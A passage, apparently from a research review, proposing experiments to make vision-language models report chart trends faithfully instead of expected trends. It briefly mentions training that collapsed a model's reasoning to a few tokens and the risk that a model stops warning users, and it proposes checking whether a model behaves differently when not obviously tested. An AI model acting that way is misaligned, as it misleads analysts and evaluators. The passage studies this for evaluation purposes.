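A less visible risk is that a model stops using what it knows to catch mistakes. An analyst wants to be told when a plot looks wrong, but a reward for the final answer doesn't encourage the model to say so. Evidence-RL's training limited full replies to 64 tokens and penalised departures from a fixed format, which left little room for a warning. Evidence-RL also tried applying the evidence margin to the model's reasoning, which then shrank to an average of 3.6 tokens on counting questions. Image-DPO, PAPO and Evidence-RL were all judged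 on answers, so we don't know whether they make models less likely to notice and report that a plot looks wrong.

### An experiment that would show faithfulness

A convincing experiment could start with an open model that reads trends well when a chart has neutral labels but reports the expected trend when the labels are real. The training charts would cover familiar subjects, with rising, falling and flat patterns equally common for each subject. A model that always reported the expected trend, or always reversed it, would then get at most a third of the available reward.

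Researchers could train four copies of the model with the same number of questions and the same computing budget.

| Training | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Reward for correct descriptions | The effect of balanced charts alone |
| The same, plus a reward for depending on the plotted points | The added value of an evidence reward |
| The same, but with the evidence reward calculated from random regions | Whether the choice of region matters |
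| Reward for correct descriptions, with grey rectangles instead of charts | What the model learns from text alone |

The evidence reward is easier to calculate for charts than for photographs because the researchers have the plotting code. They can keep the labels, redraw the points with a different trend and check whether the model becomes less likely to give the original description. Unlike random masking, this separates dependence on the data from dependence on the axis labels. It also works for trends, which can't be hidden by masking a single region.

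The test would use subjects and chart types absent from training. If the model learned from cars and house prices, for example, the test might cover medicine and sport. Each subject would need matched plots of the expected trend, its reverse and no trend, plus neutral versions to check whether the model can read the charts. All images should have the same resolution, because Jiang and colleagues found that the slight advantage of their redrawn charts disappeared when they reduced the image size. The pattern of errors would then show what the model had learned.

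| Habit | Expected trend | Reversed trend | No trend | General question beside a reversed plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the expectation | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Reverses the expectation | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Follows any picture | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Reports faithfully | Right | Right | Right | Right |

A general question, such as "How does fuel economy usually vary with horsepower?", is needed to distinguish a faithful model from one that answers from the picture even when asked about the usual relationship. Plots with no trend are needed because a model could get every reversed plot right just by contradicting its expectation. Sun and colleagues sort replies about altered images into correct, prior-following and other. Sorting replies about plots the same way would show whether training had replaced expected answers with correct ones or only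 with new mistakes.

A reply should earn credit for describing the trend correctly and separate credit for saying that the trend conflicts with expectations, but no credit if it hedges by giving both directions. Graders should also count false warnings about ordinary plots, using a test set where conflicts are as rare as they are in practice, because false warnings can easily outnumber correct ones when conflicts are rare.

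With 200 independent subjects and 80% accuracy, the margin of error would be about 5.5 points either way, which is small enough to detect gains like those on FREAK. The evidence reward would pass if it beat the random-region version on reversed and flat plots without losing accuracy on ordinary plots or general questions.

Some of the plots should have inverted axes, to check that training hasn't made the model rely on the shape of a line more than on the axis scale. Others should appear midway through realistic analysis sessions, with no sign that the data might be unusual, to check whether the model still reports what a plot shows when it isn't obviously being tested.
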